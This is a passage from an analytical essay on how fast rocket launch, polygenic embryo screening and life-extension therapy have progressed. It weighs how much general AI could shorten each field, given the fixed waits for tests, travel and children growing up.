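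These 11 years are close to the 12 years of the invented drug project, but the time was used differently. A Starship test lasts a day at most. Most of the time went on designing rockets, building them, working out why they failed and getting permission to fly again. AI that was good at engineering could shorten much of this work, and robots run by AI might shorten it further. So the comparative reading of the AI-first claim, that progress would be much faster with general AI, could be true of launch.

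A company that wanted a whole Falcon 9 could get its low price within a few years of the rocket's first flight, but the prices NASA pays for launches have risen. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) reports an analysis of the agency's launches from 1996 to 2024. The price per kilogram averaged $152,000 and rose by about 2.8 percent a year after inflation. The trend did not change significantly after a new launch provider entered the market in 2016.

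That average is not comparable with $3,868, because NASA's science probes are often light, many travel far beyond low orbit, and the agency generally pays for a whole rocket and extra checks. A price per kilogram can also be misleading for small satellites. Zou and Burch note that a company sharing a ride may have to buy a minimum slot of 50 kilograms, so the owner of a 10-kilogram satellite pays five times the advertised rate. Still, if competition had forced SpaceX to pass on its savings, there should have been some sign of it in NASA's bills by 2024. Terzi and Nicoli cite the same analysis as evidence that a company with little competition may be keeping prices up.

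By one estimate, SpaceX launches about 75 percent of the world's payload, and its rivals are some way behind. Blue Origin's large rocket, New Glenn, had flown only three times when it exploded on the launch pad during a test in May 2026. Galinger (2026), in *Starship’s real test may begin after launch*, adds that SpaceX also operates satellites, so some of its customers rely on a competitor to launch theirs. More capable AI would not solve this problem unless it also helped other companies catch up.

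### Whether public money explains it

Government money alone does not explain why launch has become cheaper. The critic in the LessWrong thread thought that SpaceX depended on government subsidies, and governments do pay it a great deal for carrying cargo and astronauts, launching military satellites and building a Moon lander. But governments also paid for the shuttle, and Jones describes the Russian and European launch industries as heavily subsidised. If public money were enough, launch would have become cheap decades earlier.

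A better version of the objection is that the flyaway cost leaves out development, which taxpayers helped to fund. The omission is small for Falcon 9, whose original development cost of $443 million comes to about $120 a kilogram when spread over the full capacity of its 165 flights in 2025 alone. That figure excludes the additional cost of making the booster reusable. For now, leaving out development makes a very large difference for Starship, because it has taken ten years and has so far delivered only 52 satellites.

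Most of SpaceX's launches since 2023 have also carried its own Starlink satellites, which earn money from internet subscribers. Some of those subscribers are governments, but a private business now supplies most of the demand for its launches.

### Whether anyone needs so much launch

Galinger warns that companies could build launch capacity faster than anyone finds a use for it. A forecast by the consultancy Novaspace, reported by New Space Economy, gives this some support. Novaspace expects the core space market to grow from $236 billion in 2025 to about $323 billion in 2034. That is only 3.5 percent a year, while Terzi and Nicoli put payload growth at 13.3 percent.

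The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Launching 4,900 tonnes at $3,868 a kilogram costs about $19 billion, while launching 32,000 tonnes at $273 a kilogram costs less than $9 billion. The world could launch 6.5 times as much for less than half the money, as long as SpaceX charged close to its costs. But customers would also have to pay for the satellites, and SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep its prices up if its revenue was about to halve.

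SpaceX plans to supply much of the demand itself. It wants to launch 100,000 of its new Starlink satellites and a million more that would serve as AI data centres, according to Wall. If it does, AI will have helped make launch cheaper by increasing demand rather than by designing rockets. If investors lose interest in orbital data centres, Starship may fly too seldom to reach its lowest costs.

None of this demand comes from passengers, and the cost of taking people to orbit has fallen more slowly than the cost of launching satellites. Flights to the International Space Station need a capsule as well as a rocket. According to Jones, Falcon 9 with its Dragon capsule delivers cargo there for about $25,000 a kilogram, compared with $105,800 for the shuttle. That cost fell about fourfold between the two rockets, while the cost of reaching low orbit fell more than twentyfold. A commercial space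 station would still need to find enough people willing to pay for a stay.

### From orbit to Mars

Terzi and Nicoli argue that cheap launch opens the way to the Moon and Mars, since leaving the Earth takes most of the energy. They are right about the energy, but a Starship would reach orbit with too little fuel left to go on to either place. Other Starships would have to bring up more fuel and transfer it at very low temperatures. Smith notes that SpaceX has not yet tried this between two ships in orbit, though its contract to land American astronauts on the Moon from 2028 depends on it. People going to Mars would also need landing craft, life support, a way back, and protection from radiation during a stay of a year or more.

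Rocket engineers also lose much of their advantage over drug developers when the destination is Mars. SpaceX flew Starship twice in autumn 2026 and could apply lessons from the first flight to the second. But Earth and Mars line up for an economical flight only about once every 26 months, and the trip takes six months or more. If it took five attempts to land safely on Mars, with a redesign after each failure, the first and fifth launches would be almost nine years apart. An AI designing the rockets might need fewer attempts, but it would have to wait just as long between them.

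## How far embryo screening has come, and when it pays off

Geneticists can't tell whether choosing an embryo led to a healthier or smarter adult until the child grows up, which takes about ten times as long as the wait between attempts to land on Mars. Companies have still improved their embryo tests a great deal since 2019, with little help from AI.

### Three kinds of test

During IVF, doctors collect eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow in the laboratory for about five days. A technician can then take a few cells from each embryo and read some of its DNA.

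The most common embryo test counts chromosomes. An embryo with one too many or too few usually fails to implant or miscarries, although a third copy of chromosome 21 can lead to a child with Down syndrome. Couples who carry a mutation for a disease such as cystic fibrosis can also have their embryos tested for that single gene, which clinics have offered since the early 1990s. Both tests are routine, and millions of embryos are tested each year, according to *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021), a review of genetic prediction. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) considers single-gene testing acceptable even for diseases that begin in adulthood, according to its opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic adult-onset conditions* (2024).

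Polygenic scores are the disputed part of embryo screening. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls their use experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling. The first baby whose parents used polygenic screening was born in mid-2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Several American companies now sell the service. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that one of them, Nucleus Genomics, says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence.

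Embryo screening prices vary widely. Astral Codex Ten's comparison of screening companies, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, lists one test at $3,250. Herasight charges $50,000 for its standard product and about $20,000 for a version that doesn't predict intelligence, according to *The practical guide to superbabies*, a LessWrong discussion. Parents also have to pay for IVF, which costs tens of thousands of dollars a cycle in the United States (Live Science, 2026).

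American law allows all of these tests. British clinics may screen embryos only for serious disease, as PET's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explained in 2019, and the limits there are still under discussion. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks where to draw the line now that parents can learn more about an embryo than doctors can use.

### Cheap DNA and large studies

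Written out as a formula, a polygenic score is

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each b is that variant's estimated effect on the trait. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, so researchers need data from hundreds of thousands of people to estimate the effects. Studies this large were unaffordable until DNA became cheap to read.

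The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007. Four years later it was below $8,000, because laboratories had switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. By 2022 it was about $525, a roughly 180,000-fold drop in 21 years. The cost of reaching orbit fell about 22-fold in 65 years. Most genetic studies use an even cheaper method, a chip that reads only selected variants, which cost about $20 a person in 2016.

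Studies of cognitive ability and related traits grew from fewer than 10,000 people in 2008 to more than a million in 2018. UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health records from half a million volunteers, made much of this growth possible.

Cheap chemistry and volunteers contributed far more to the scores than specialised AI did, and general AI contributed nothing. The main method is regression, which is older than computers, with statistical refinements to stop chance findings from distorting the score. Herasight did use a neural network to estimate missing test results for some UK Biobank volunteers from other facts about them, such as their jobs. IVF clinics also use AI to help choose embryos, as *Picking the 'best' embryo* (Delange, 2026) discusses, but those programs mostly use images to judge which embryo is most likely to produce a pregnancy.

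### What the best of ten is worth

Suppose a couple has n embryos and implants the one with the highest score. On average, it will exceed the couple's typical embryo by

gain = σ × √(R²/2) × m(n)

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation, R² is the share of variation that the score explains, and m(n) is how far the best of n usually exceeds the average, as in the earlier model of choosing drugs. The value of m(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

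The formula divides R² by two because embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated people do. A child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random deviation, which depends on which half of each parent's DNA the child receives. If the score has variance V in the population, the average of two unrelated parents' scores has variance V/2, since averaging two independent numbers halves the variance. Children as a group also have variance V, so the random deviation must account for the other V/2. Parents choosing among their embryos can select only on this deviation.

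IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a genetic score explains 5 percent of the variation in IQ, the gain from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos is 15 × √0.025 × 1.54, or about 3.6 points. The table shows the gain for other cases.

| Variation explained (R²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 15% | 4.8 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

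In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues simulated the embryos of 500 couples, using a genetic score that explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. Choosing the top-scoring embryo gave a gain of about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the usual number in an IVF cycle.

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives a much higher figure, 11.5 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, in a table that the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5, which amounts to an R² of 50 percent. The two papers agree on the arithmetic. Their figures differ because Shulman and Bostrom assumed an excellent score, while Karavani and colleagues used the one available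 in 2019.

### Tests on brothers and sisters

Nobody can yet compare a screened embryo with the adult it became, so researchers test the genetic scores on adult siblings. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 families with about ten adult children each. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in 7 families, compared with about 3 expected by chance. In 5 families, the highest-scoring child was shorter than the family average (Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*).

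The average gain from embryo selection is a poor predictor of any one child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues calculated the result of choosing among ten embryos of average parents, using a score that explained 15 percent of the variation in IQ and the parents' abilities to sharpen the prediction. Even with that information, the chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, a 95 percent range of 88 to 125, and about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

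Many scores are also less accurate among siblings than among strangers. Some of a score's accuracy among strangers can come from differences in their ancestry, or in the kind of home their parents' genes helped to create. Siblings share both, so that part of the accuracy disappears when parents compare embryos, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains.

Herasight's researchers checked for this in 4,642 pairs of UK Biobank siblings whom they had left out of the data used to build the score. Among people in general, the score correlated at 0.41 with results on a short reasoning test (an R² of 16.4 percent). Between siblings, the correlation was 0.36 (an R² of 12.6 percent), so the score kept most of its accuracy. At that lower R², the formula gives a gain of 4.4 points from five embryos and 5.8 from ten.

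The company claims a larger gain because it corrects for the unreliability of the reasoning test, which has only 13 questions and often gives people a different result when they retake it. Dividing the sibling figure by √r, where r is the correlation between two sittings, estimates how well the genetic score would predict results on a perfectly reliable test. With r at 0.607, the sibling figure rises from 0.36 to 0.46, and the gain rises to 5.6 points from five embryos or 7.4 from ten. The correction is standard, and it is reasonable here because parents care about ability, not luck on a five-minute test.

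The formula also accounts for the companies' advertised figures. Herasight estimates a gain of six IQ points from five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that one of the company's scientists claimed up to nine, which would take about 20 embryos by the formula. Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the best and worst embryos, the gain over picking at random is half of it, or about 7 points. Random choice is the right comparison because parents without the test would not deliberately pick the worst embryo.

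The Infinitesimal's critical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates a maximum gain of about six points from ten embryos. That is hard to reconcile with Herasight's corrected figure. Geneticists outside the company can't easily settle the matter because Herasight keeps secret how it calculates its score. One of the journal's three reviewers wanted to reject the study for this reason. A good test would be to give an independent group Herasight's scores for siblings who had all taken a long, reliable IQ test.

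The score also works less well for people whose ancestors were not European, because most volunteers in genetic studies are of European descent. In a study of American children, its effect was about a third smaller in African Americans and about 40 percent smaller in a small group of East Asian Americans.

If Herasight's results hold up, prediction has improved fast. In 2019 Shai Carmi, who led the work with Karavani, thought that bigger gains for IQ might be possible "in 20 years or so". In the seven years since, the share of variation between siblings that a score explains (R²) appears to have roughly tripled. The gain to parents grows with the square root of R², so it would now be about 1.7 times as large.

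### Disease risk, absolute and relative

Geneticists model disease risk as a hidden scale that follows a bell curve, with everyone beyond some threshold falling ill. Suppose a genetic score explains 10 percent of the variation on this scale and couples implant the lowest-risk embryo of five. The average risk would fall from 10 percent to about 5.9 percent for a common disease, and from 1 percent to about 0.44 percent for a rarer one. The relative reduction is larger for the rarer disease (56 percent, compared with 41), but the absolute reduction is much smaller (about half a percentage point, compared with four).

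Companies can therefore quote a large percentage reduction in risk for a disease that few of their customers' children would have had. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) gives type 1 diabetes as an example. Screening might lower a child's risk by 35 percent, but since only 0.34 percent of Americans have the disease, the absolute reduction would be 0.12 percentage points. About 830 couples would have to use the test to prevent one case. A couple with a strong family history would gain more, because their children start with a higher risk.

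*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) showed that the benefit also depends on how parents use the scores. Discarding only the embryos at very high risk cuts relative risk by less than 10 percent, while choosing the lowest-risk embryo can cut it by close to 50 percent for some diseases. For the example disease that affects 1 percent of people, embryos in the top 2 percent of scores have about five times the usual risk, but most couples have no such embryo to discard, and these embryos account for only about a tenth of all cases.

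Herasight says it has tested scores for 17 diseases within families. In *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, it concludes that screening can substantially reduce risk, particularly in families with a history of diabetes, heart disease or certain cancers. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) tested scores developed in 1.5 million people in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, which the founder of Nucleus co-wrote. Companies thus produce much of the newest evidence about their own products, although anyone with access to a large biobank could test scores on the adult siblings in it.

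### What the professional societies object to

The American fertility society says clinics should not offer polygenic screening outside supervised research. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics calls it "not yet appropriate for clinical use", in a statement quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*.

ASRM points out that nobody can know how well the scores predict adult diseases until today's embryos are adults. Sibling studies answer much of this objection, but they can't show how well the scores will work in a different environment. UK Biobank's volunteers were born between the 1930s and about 1970. Children born in 2027 will eat different food and take different medicines, and a gene that raised the risk of heart disease among smokers may raise it less in people who never smoke.

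The society also worries that couples will go through extra rounds of IVF in search of a better embryo, or lose a chance of pregnancy by rejecting healthy ones. These risks are good reasons for fertile couples not to start IVF just for the scores, but weaker reasons to keep the scores from a couple who already have five embryos and must pick one. *From Genotype to Phenotype* notes that before genetic testing, doctors usually chose embryos by appearance alone.

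Another objection is that one gene can affect several traits, so parents who select for intelligence might unknowingly select for something harmful. Carmi Lab mentions genetic correlations between higher IQ and both autism and anorexia. Herasight looked for such effects in American children and found slightly fewer autistic symptoms among those with high scores. But the children were unrelated, so differences between their families may explain part of that result. Among siblings, those with higher scores tended to have more education and income, but they were no happier.

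ASRM's opinion does not discuss intelligence or height, on the grounds that choosing such traits is outside reproductive medicine. This leaves patients who will buy tests for these traits anyway without advice from the doctors best placed to give it.

### What limits further gains

Better data would improve prediction the most. Recent studies of whole genomes suggest that common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 percent of the variation in cognitive ability. A genetic score that explained 35 percent would give a gain of about 7 IQ points when choosing among five embryos. Building that score would take sequenced genomes and results from a good intelligence test for hundreds of thousands of people. Governments could pay for that now. AI might extract a little more from the existing data, but it can't recover what a 13-question test didn't measure.

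The number of eggs is a harder limit. Many eggs never become embryos, the best embryo may fail to implant, and women produce fewer usable eggs as they age. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses using records from two groups of patients. Including the losses cut the expected gain from about 3 points with ten embryos to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Doctors can't safely collect many more eggs in one cycle.

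Law is less of an obstacle to embryo screening in the United States than in Britain, and new methods may make bans harder to enforce. Herasight has found a way to calculate polygenic scores from the routine chromosome test, which reads only scattered fragments of an embryo's DNA. An embryo inherits long stretches of its parents' chromosomes, so a program with the parents' full genomes can work out which stretches the fragments came from and fill in the rest. Clinics need no special equipment, and parents who obtain the raw data could send it abroad for scoring.

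A lack of ideas has not seriously held back embryo scoring, but it may hold back more powerful techniques, such as editing many genes at once. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that such editing "may be quite a few years away". He prioritizes making more eggs.

### Eggs made from other cells

In principle, a laboratory could turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells and grow as many eggs from them as she wanted. Japanese researchers did this with mice in 2016, and the eggs produced healthy, fertile pups. In 2023 a team under Katsuhiko Hayashi produced pups from eggs made from male cells. With human stem cells, researchers had made only early forerunners of eggs by 2025. That year Hayashi told the Guardian he expected working human eggs or sperm in about seven years.

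In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shortcut to making eggs. They replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with one from a skin cell, then prompted the egg to discard half its chromosomes. They made 82 eggs this way. After fertilisation, about 9 percent grew into six-day-old embryos, all with abnormal chromosomes. The team expects a clinical trial to be at least ten years away. The method might help infertile couples, but it wouldn't give parents many more embryos to choose from, because each egg it makes uses up a donated one.

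Such dates have slipped before. Branwen wrote about a decade ago that researchers had begun to talk about having the technology in 5 or 10 years. *Iterated embryo selection*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, has at different times given the median forecast for the first birth from such cells on the prediction site Metaculus as 2033 and 2036.

More eggs alone would help only up to a point. With a score that explains 15 percent of the variation, screening a hundred embryos gives a gain of 10.3 points, about twice the gain from screening five embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* gives similar figures and notes that the gain barely grows beyond about 40 embryos.

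Much larger changes would require repeated selection. Laboratories would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine those, and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less, so many generations could fit into the time one child takes to grow up. Without repeated selection, they expected embryo selection to have significant "but likely not drastic" effects over 50 years. Children born through repeated selection would be less closely related to the couple raising them, and laboratories would have to avoid inbreeding. In surveys on the Forum page, only 13 to 28 percent of the public approved of screening embryos for intelligence, although opinion of IVF improved greatly after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

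AI could help a lot here, because finding the right chemical signals for each step means trying many combinations. But a human egg takes months to mature, and regulators would probably want to follow the first children for years before allowing wide use.

### Waiting for the child to grow up

The payback lag depends on what parents hope to gain. Counting from the day they choose an embryo, it is roughly as follows.

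| Benefit | Years until it appears |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a miscarriage caused by abnormal chromosomes | Less than 1 |
| Avoiding a single-gene disease of early childhood | 1 to 5 |
| Higher ability as an adult | About 19 |
| Research by a person with a doctorate | About 28 |
| Less heart disease or type 2 diabetes | 50 or more |

The routine tests bring benefits soonest, and the disputed ones take a generation or more. The child born in 2020 will turn 18 in 2038 and could finish a doctorate around 2047. If the first baby from a laboratory-made egg arrived in 2033, any research by that person would begin around 2060. This wait is the fixed delay L in Amodei's reasoning, and no AI can shorten it. If a much better test took ten years to develop and the children began research 28 years later, AI that did the development ten times as fast would cut the total from 38 years to 29. The same wait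 is why the plan to raise smarter people before building advanced AI needs such a long pause.

The benefit of a longer life takes even longer to arrive. Herasight claims that most couples gain 1 to 4 years of healthy life for their child, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author found a gain of 1.66 years when he tried the company's index on a set of twenty embryos. At $50,000, that is about $30,000 per healthy year, which many health systems would consider good value for a drug. But the extra years come at the end of life. If they arrive 65 years from now and people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the price is equivalent to paying about $200,000 for each healthy year gained today.

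Effects on whole countries would also be small at first. IVF accounted for about 2.6 percent of American births in 2023, and Branwen doubted that the share would ever exceed about 10 percent. If a tenth of parents used IVF and their children gained 5 points each, the average for all children born that year would rise by half a point.

Parents pay for embryo screening before the child is born, so a company can earn its money back within months, even though nobody can tell for decades whether its predictions for that child were right. The delay therefore doesn't discourage investors as it does with drugs whose effects take years to measure. But it also means buyers can't rely on experience to drive out bad tests, and companies have little reason to compete on accuracy unless someone checks their scores on the same group of adult siblings, whose outcomes are already known.

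## How fast life extension has moved, and how long its tests take

Governments have counted deaths by age since the eighteenth century, so records of life expectancy go back much further than records of progress in rockets or embryo tests. They are easy to misread, because people can live longer on average without ageing more slowly.

### Three months a year

Life expectancy at birth is how long newborns would live on average if they faced today's death rates at every age. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel plotted the highest life expectancy for women in any country in each year. This record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000, "at a steady pace of 3 months per year" (quoted in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026). During that time, it repeatedly passed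 limits that experts had proposed.

Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in 2024 that the rise in life expectancy has slowed. They studied the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. According to the longevity doctor Peter Attia, they counted a gain of 0.3 years per calendar year as "radical life extension", which is close to the American average for the twentieth century. They conclude that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100, in a passage quoted in Farrelly's *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024). Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. But Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension implausible this century only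 if nobody manages to slow ageing markedly, and life-extension companies are trying to slow it.

The preprint *Human life expectancies are still rising* replies that Oeppen and Vaupel wrote about whichever country had the highest life expectancy each year, while Olshansky and colleagues followed a fixed list of countries. It concludes that the last two decades confirm the old trend. The figures for women are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Life expectancy for Japanese women rose from 84.6 years in 2000 to about 87.5 in 2019, or 1.8 months a year. At the old trend's three months a year, it would have passed 89, and even women in Hong Kong had reached only about 88.

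Bonnet and colleagues give the optimists better support. They compared 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019 and found that the average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from around 100 days to 55 for men and from 72 days to 35 for women. The gains shrank much less in the longest-lived tenth of regions, and the highest regional life expectancy kept rising almost in a straight line, so the leading regions have not reached a limit. But the women's record rose by only 49 days a year, about half the pace Oeppen and Vaupel found. The slowdown elsewhere was associated with death rates between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose across large parts of Germany and France. Those regions could catch up with their neighbours without any new science.

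In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) studied how long people live by year of birth. In the leading countries, people born from 1900 to 1938 lived an average of 0.46 years longer with each successive birth year. If this had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods, the researchers instead expect gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, and they expect none of these groups to reach an average of 100. Some of the methods had underestimated past gains, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown.

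### Whose deaths medicine prevented

Most of the slowdown comes from smaller declines in deaths among the young. The table shows the average gain in life expectancy from one birth year to the next in Switzerland, and how much of it came from fewer deaths in each age group. The figures are from Andrade and colleagues, and those for the later birth years are partly forecasts.

| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 |
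|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.24 years | 0.07 years |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Vaccines, clean water and antibiotics saved so many children that few child deaths are left to prevent. The gain in life expectancy from people over 60 living longer has always been small and has hardly changed. American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, a review of health in old age. The years an American could expect after turning 65 rose only from about 12 to about 18.5.

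Even the gains after 65 need not mean slower ageing. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age:

death rate at age x = a × 2^(x/8)

Better medicine and less smoking have mostly lowered a, which cuts the risk at every age by the same proportion. Slowing ageing would lengthen the eight years, and that number has changed little. Death rates among people over 65 in rich countries fell by 30.2 percent between 1990 and 2019, according to Olshansky and colleagues, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*. By the formula, that is like making everyone about four years younger, a gain of 0.14 years per calendar year. The longest lives have not grown longer, as Harvard biologist William Mair points out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now*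 (2024). Nobody has yet outlived Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

The record is therefore poor evidence about how hard it is to slow ageing. Almost all of it comes from treating or preventing particular diseases, and hardly anyone has given people a drug meant to slow ageing and waited to see whether it worked.

### Fewer new drugs for the money

The cost of developing drugs in general is a better guide to what ageing researchers face. That cost doubled about every nine years from 1950, a trend known as Eroom's law.

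Scannell and colleagues described the trend in 2012 and proposed four causes. First, a new drug has to beat the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. The researchers compared this to a music business in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles, and the Beatles' records were free. Second, regulators grow stricter after each disaster and seldom relax. Third, companies used to add staff and money without much evidence that either helped. Fourth, companies put too much faith in screening huge numbers of compounds against isolated targets.

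An ageing drug would have no older drugs to compete with. But it would face more caution from regulators, because healthy people would take it for decades and nobody would accept serious side effects in return for a distant benefit.

Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010. The FDA's main drug centre approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year between 2017 and 2024. Research spending also rose a lot, so output per dollar has mostly levelled off rather than recovered. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so they need smaller trials but help fewer people.

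Genetics probably helped too. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease. Companies have that evidence mainly because DNA sequencing is cheap. The improvement began a decade before AlphaFold 2, so AI can't have started it.

### From four genes to one man's eye

The most advanced attempt to make old cells young again in people is ER-100, a gene therapy from the Boston company Life Biosciences. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, and chemical tags on the DNA help determine which genes a cell uses. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found that switching on four genes in an adult mouse cell returns it to a state like that of an embryo's cells. ER-100 grew out of this discovery, for which Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012.

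A cell that is fully reset loses its specialised function, and mice whose cells were reset too far grew tumours. Researchers therefore tried switching the genes on only briefly, which they call partial reprogramming. In 2016 a team at the Salk Institute used short bursts to lengthen the lives of mice with a disease that mimics rapid ageing. David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard dropped the gene most closely linked to cancer and kept the other three. In 2020 it reported that those three genes helped damaged optic nerves regrow in mice, and restored sight in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A review, *Organ‐Specific Dedifferentiation and Epigenetic Remodeling in In Vivo Reprogramming*, reports that mice had the genes switched on for more than 20 months without developing tumours in the retina.

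Life Biosciences then tested its treatment in monkeys. Hutton (2024), in *Life Biosciences reports advances in nonhuman primate studies on partial epigenetic reprogramming*, describes better vision in treated monkeys with an injury resembling NAION, a type of optic nerve stroke.

Published dates for the first human treatment differ because they refer to different events. The FDA cleared the trial in late January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The trial's registry entry, copied in Tundra Space's *A Phase 1 Single Dose Study to Evaluate the Safety and Tolerability*, gives 2 March as the start. A man in his early seventies received the injection in Glendale, California, in April, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first patient on 9 June.

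A doctor injects ER-100 into one eye. A harmless virus carries the three genes into the nerve cells, where they stay off unless the patient is taking the antibiotic doxycycline. Patients take it for eight weeks, along with a steroid to limit inflammation. Sinclair told National Geographic that he chose the eye partly because "the FDA loves enclosed spaces for safety reasons". Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, agreed in Scientific American's *World-first* that the eye is a good place to start, because he thinks the potential for catastrophic side effects is high.

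### What three patients can show

Life Biosciences presented its first results at an eye doctors' conference in October 2026, as Park (2026) reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. The results cover three glaucoma patients on the lowest dose, 56 days after the injection. None had a serious side effect. Two did better on a standard test that flashes faint lights at many points in the field of vision. In both, at least 28 percent of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*. The safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next group.

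Testing ER-100 in three patients shows very little about its safety. Even if the drug seriously harmed 63 percent of the people who took it, there would be a 5 percent chance that none of the three would be seriously harmed. If all 18 planned patients avoided serious harm, researchers could rule out only a risk above about 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 with that confidence would take about 300 patients, all unharmed.

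The improvement in vision is also weak evidence. Damaged parts of the eye give erratic results, so the same point can score several decibels higher or lower on another day. If the change between two tests has a standard deviation of 5 decibels, about 21 percent of points would improve by more than 4 decibels without treatment. With a standard deviation of 7 decibels, 28 percent would. Scores could rise further if the patient was more alert on day 56 or had learned how to take the test.

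The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech points out in *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) that the company has not published the average change across the whole field of vision, the patients' eye-chart results or the locations of the improved points. If those points cluster together and stay improved after the antibiotic stops, chance is a much less likely explanation. The trial has no untreated group, but doctors could compare each patient's treated eye with their other eye, since practice and alertness affect both.

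Good results in the eye would not show that the treatment makes cells younger, because it could help a damaged nerve cell without doing so. A treatment that works in the eye may also be dangerous in the liver or the brain.

### Counting the years

| Step | Years | What more intelligence could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| From Yamanaka's four genes (2006) to restored sight in mice (2020) | 14 | Perhaps half |
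| From the mouse results to permission for a human trial (January 2026) | 5 | A year or two |
| From permission to the first injection (April 2026) | 0.25 | Very little |
| From the first injection to the end of the main study (planned for 2027) | 1 to 2 | Very little |
| Following the patients after treatment (to 2032) | 5 | Nothing |

The savings in the table are guesses, but the reasons for them are fairly clear. Researchers spent most of the 14 years working out which genes to use, for how long, and in which cells. Biologists could already switch genes on and off in mice with doxycycline in 2006, so a cleverer team might have tried switching them on in short bursts years earlier. That team would have had trouble measuring the result, because good methods for reading a cell's age from its DNA tags appeared only in 2013. If researchers had needed 7 years instead of 14, the first patient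 could have had the injection in 2019.

The five years before permission included monkey studies, safety tests, manufacturing and fundraising. Better planning would have shortened some of this work, but not the time a monkey's eye takes to heal. Once the trial began, safety rules limited its speed. Doctors must watch the first patient on each new dose for 28 days before treating two more, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*.

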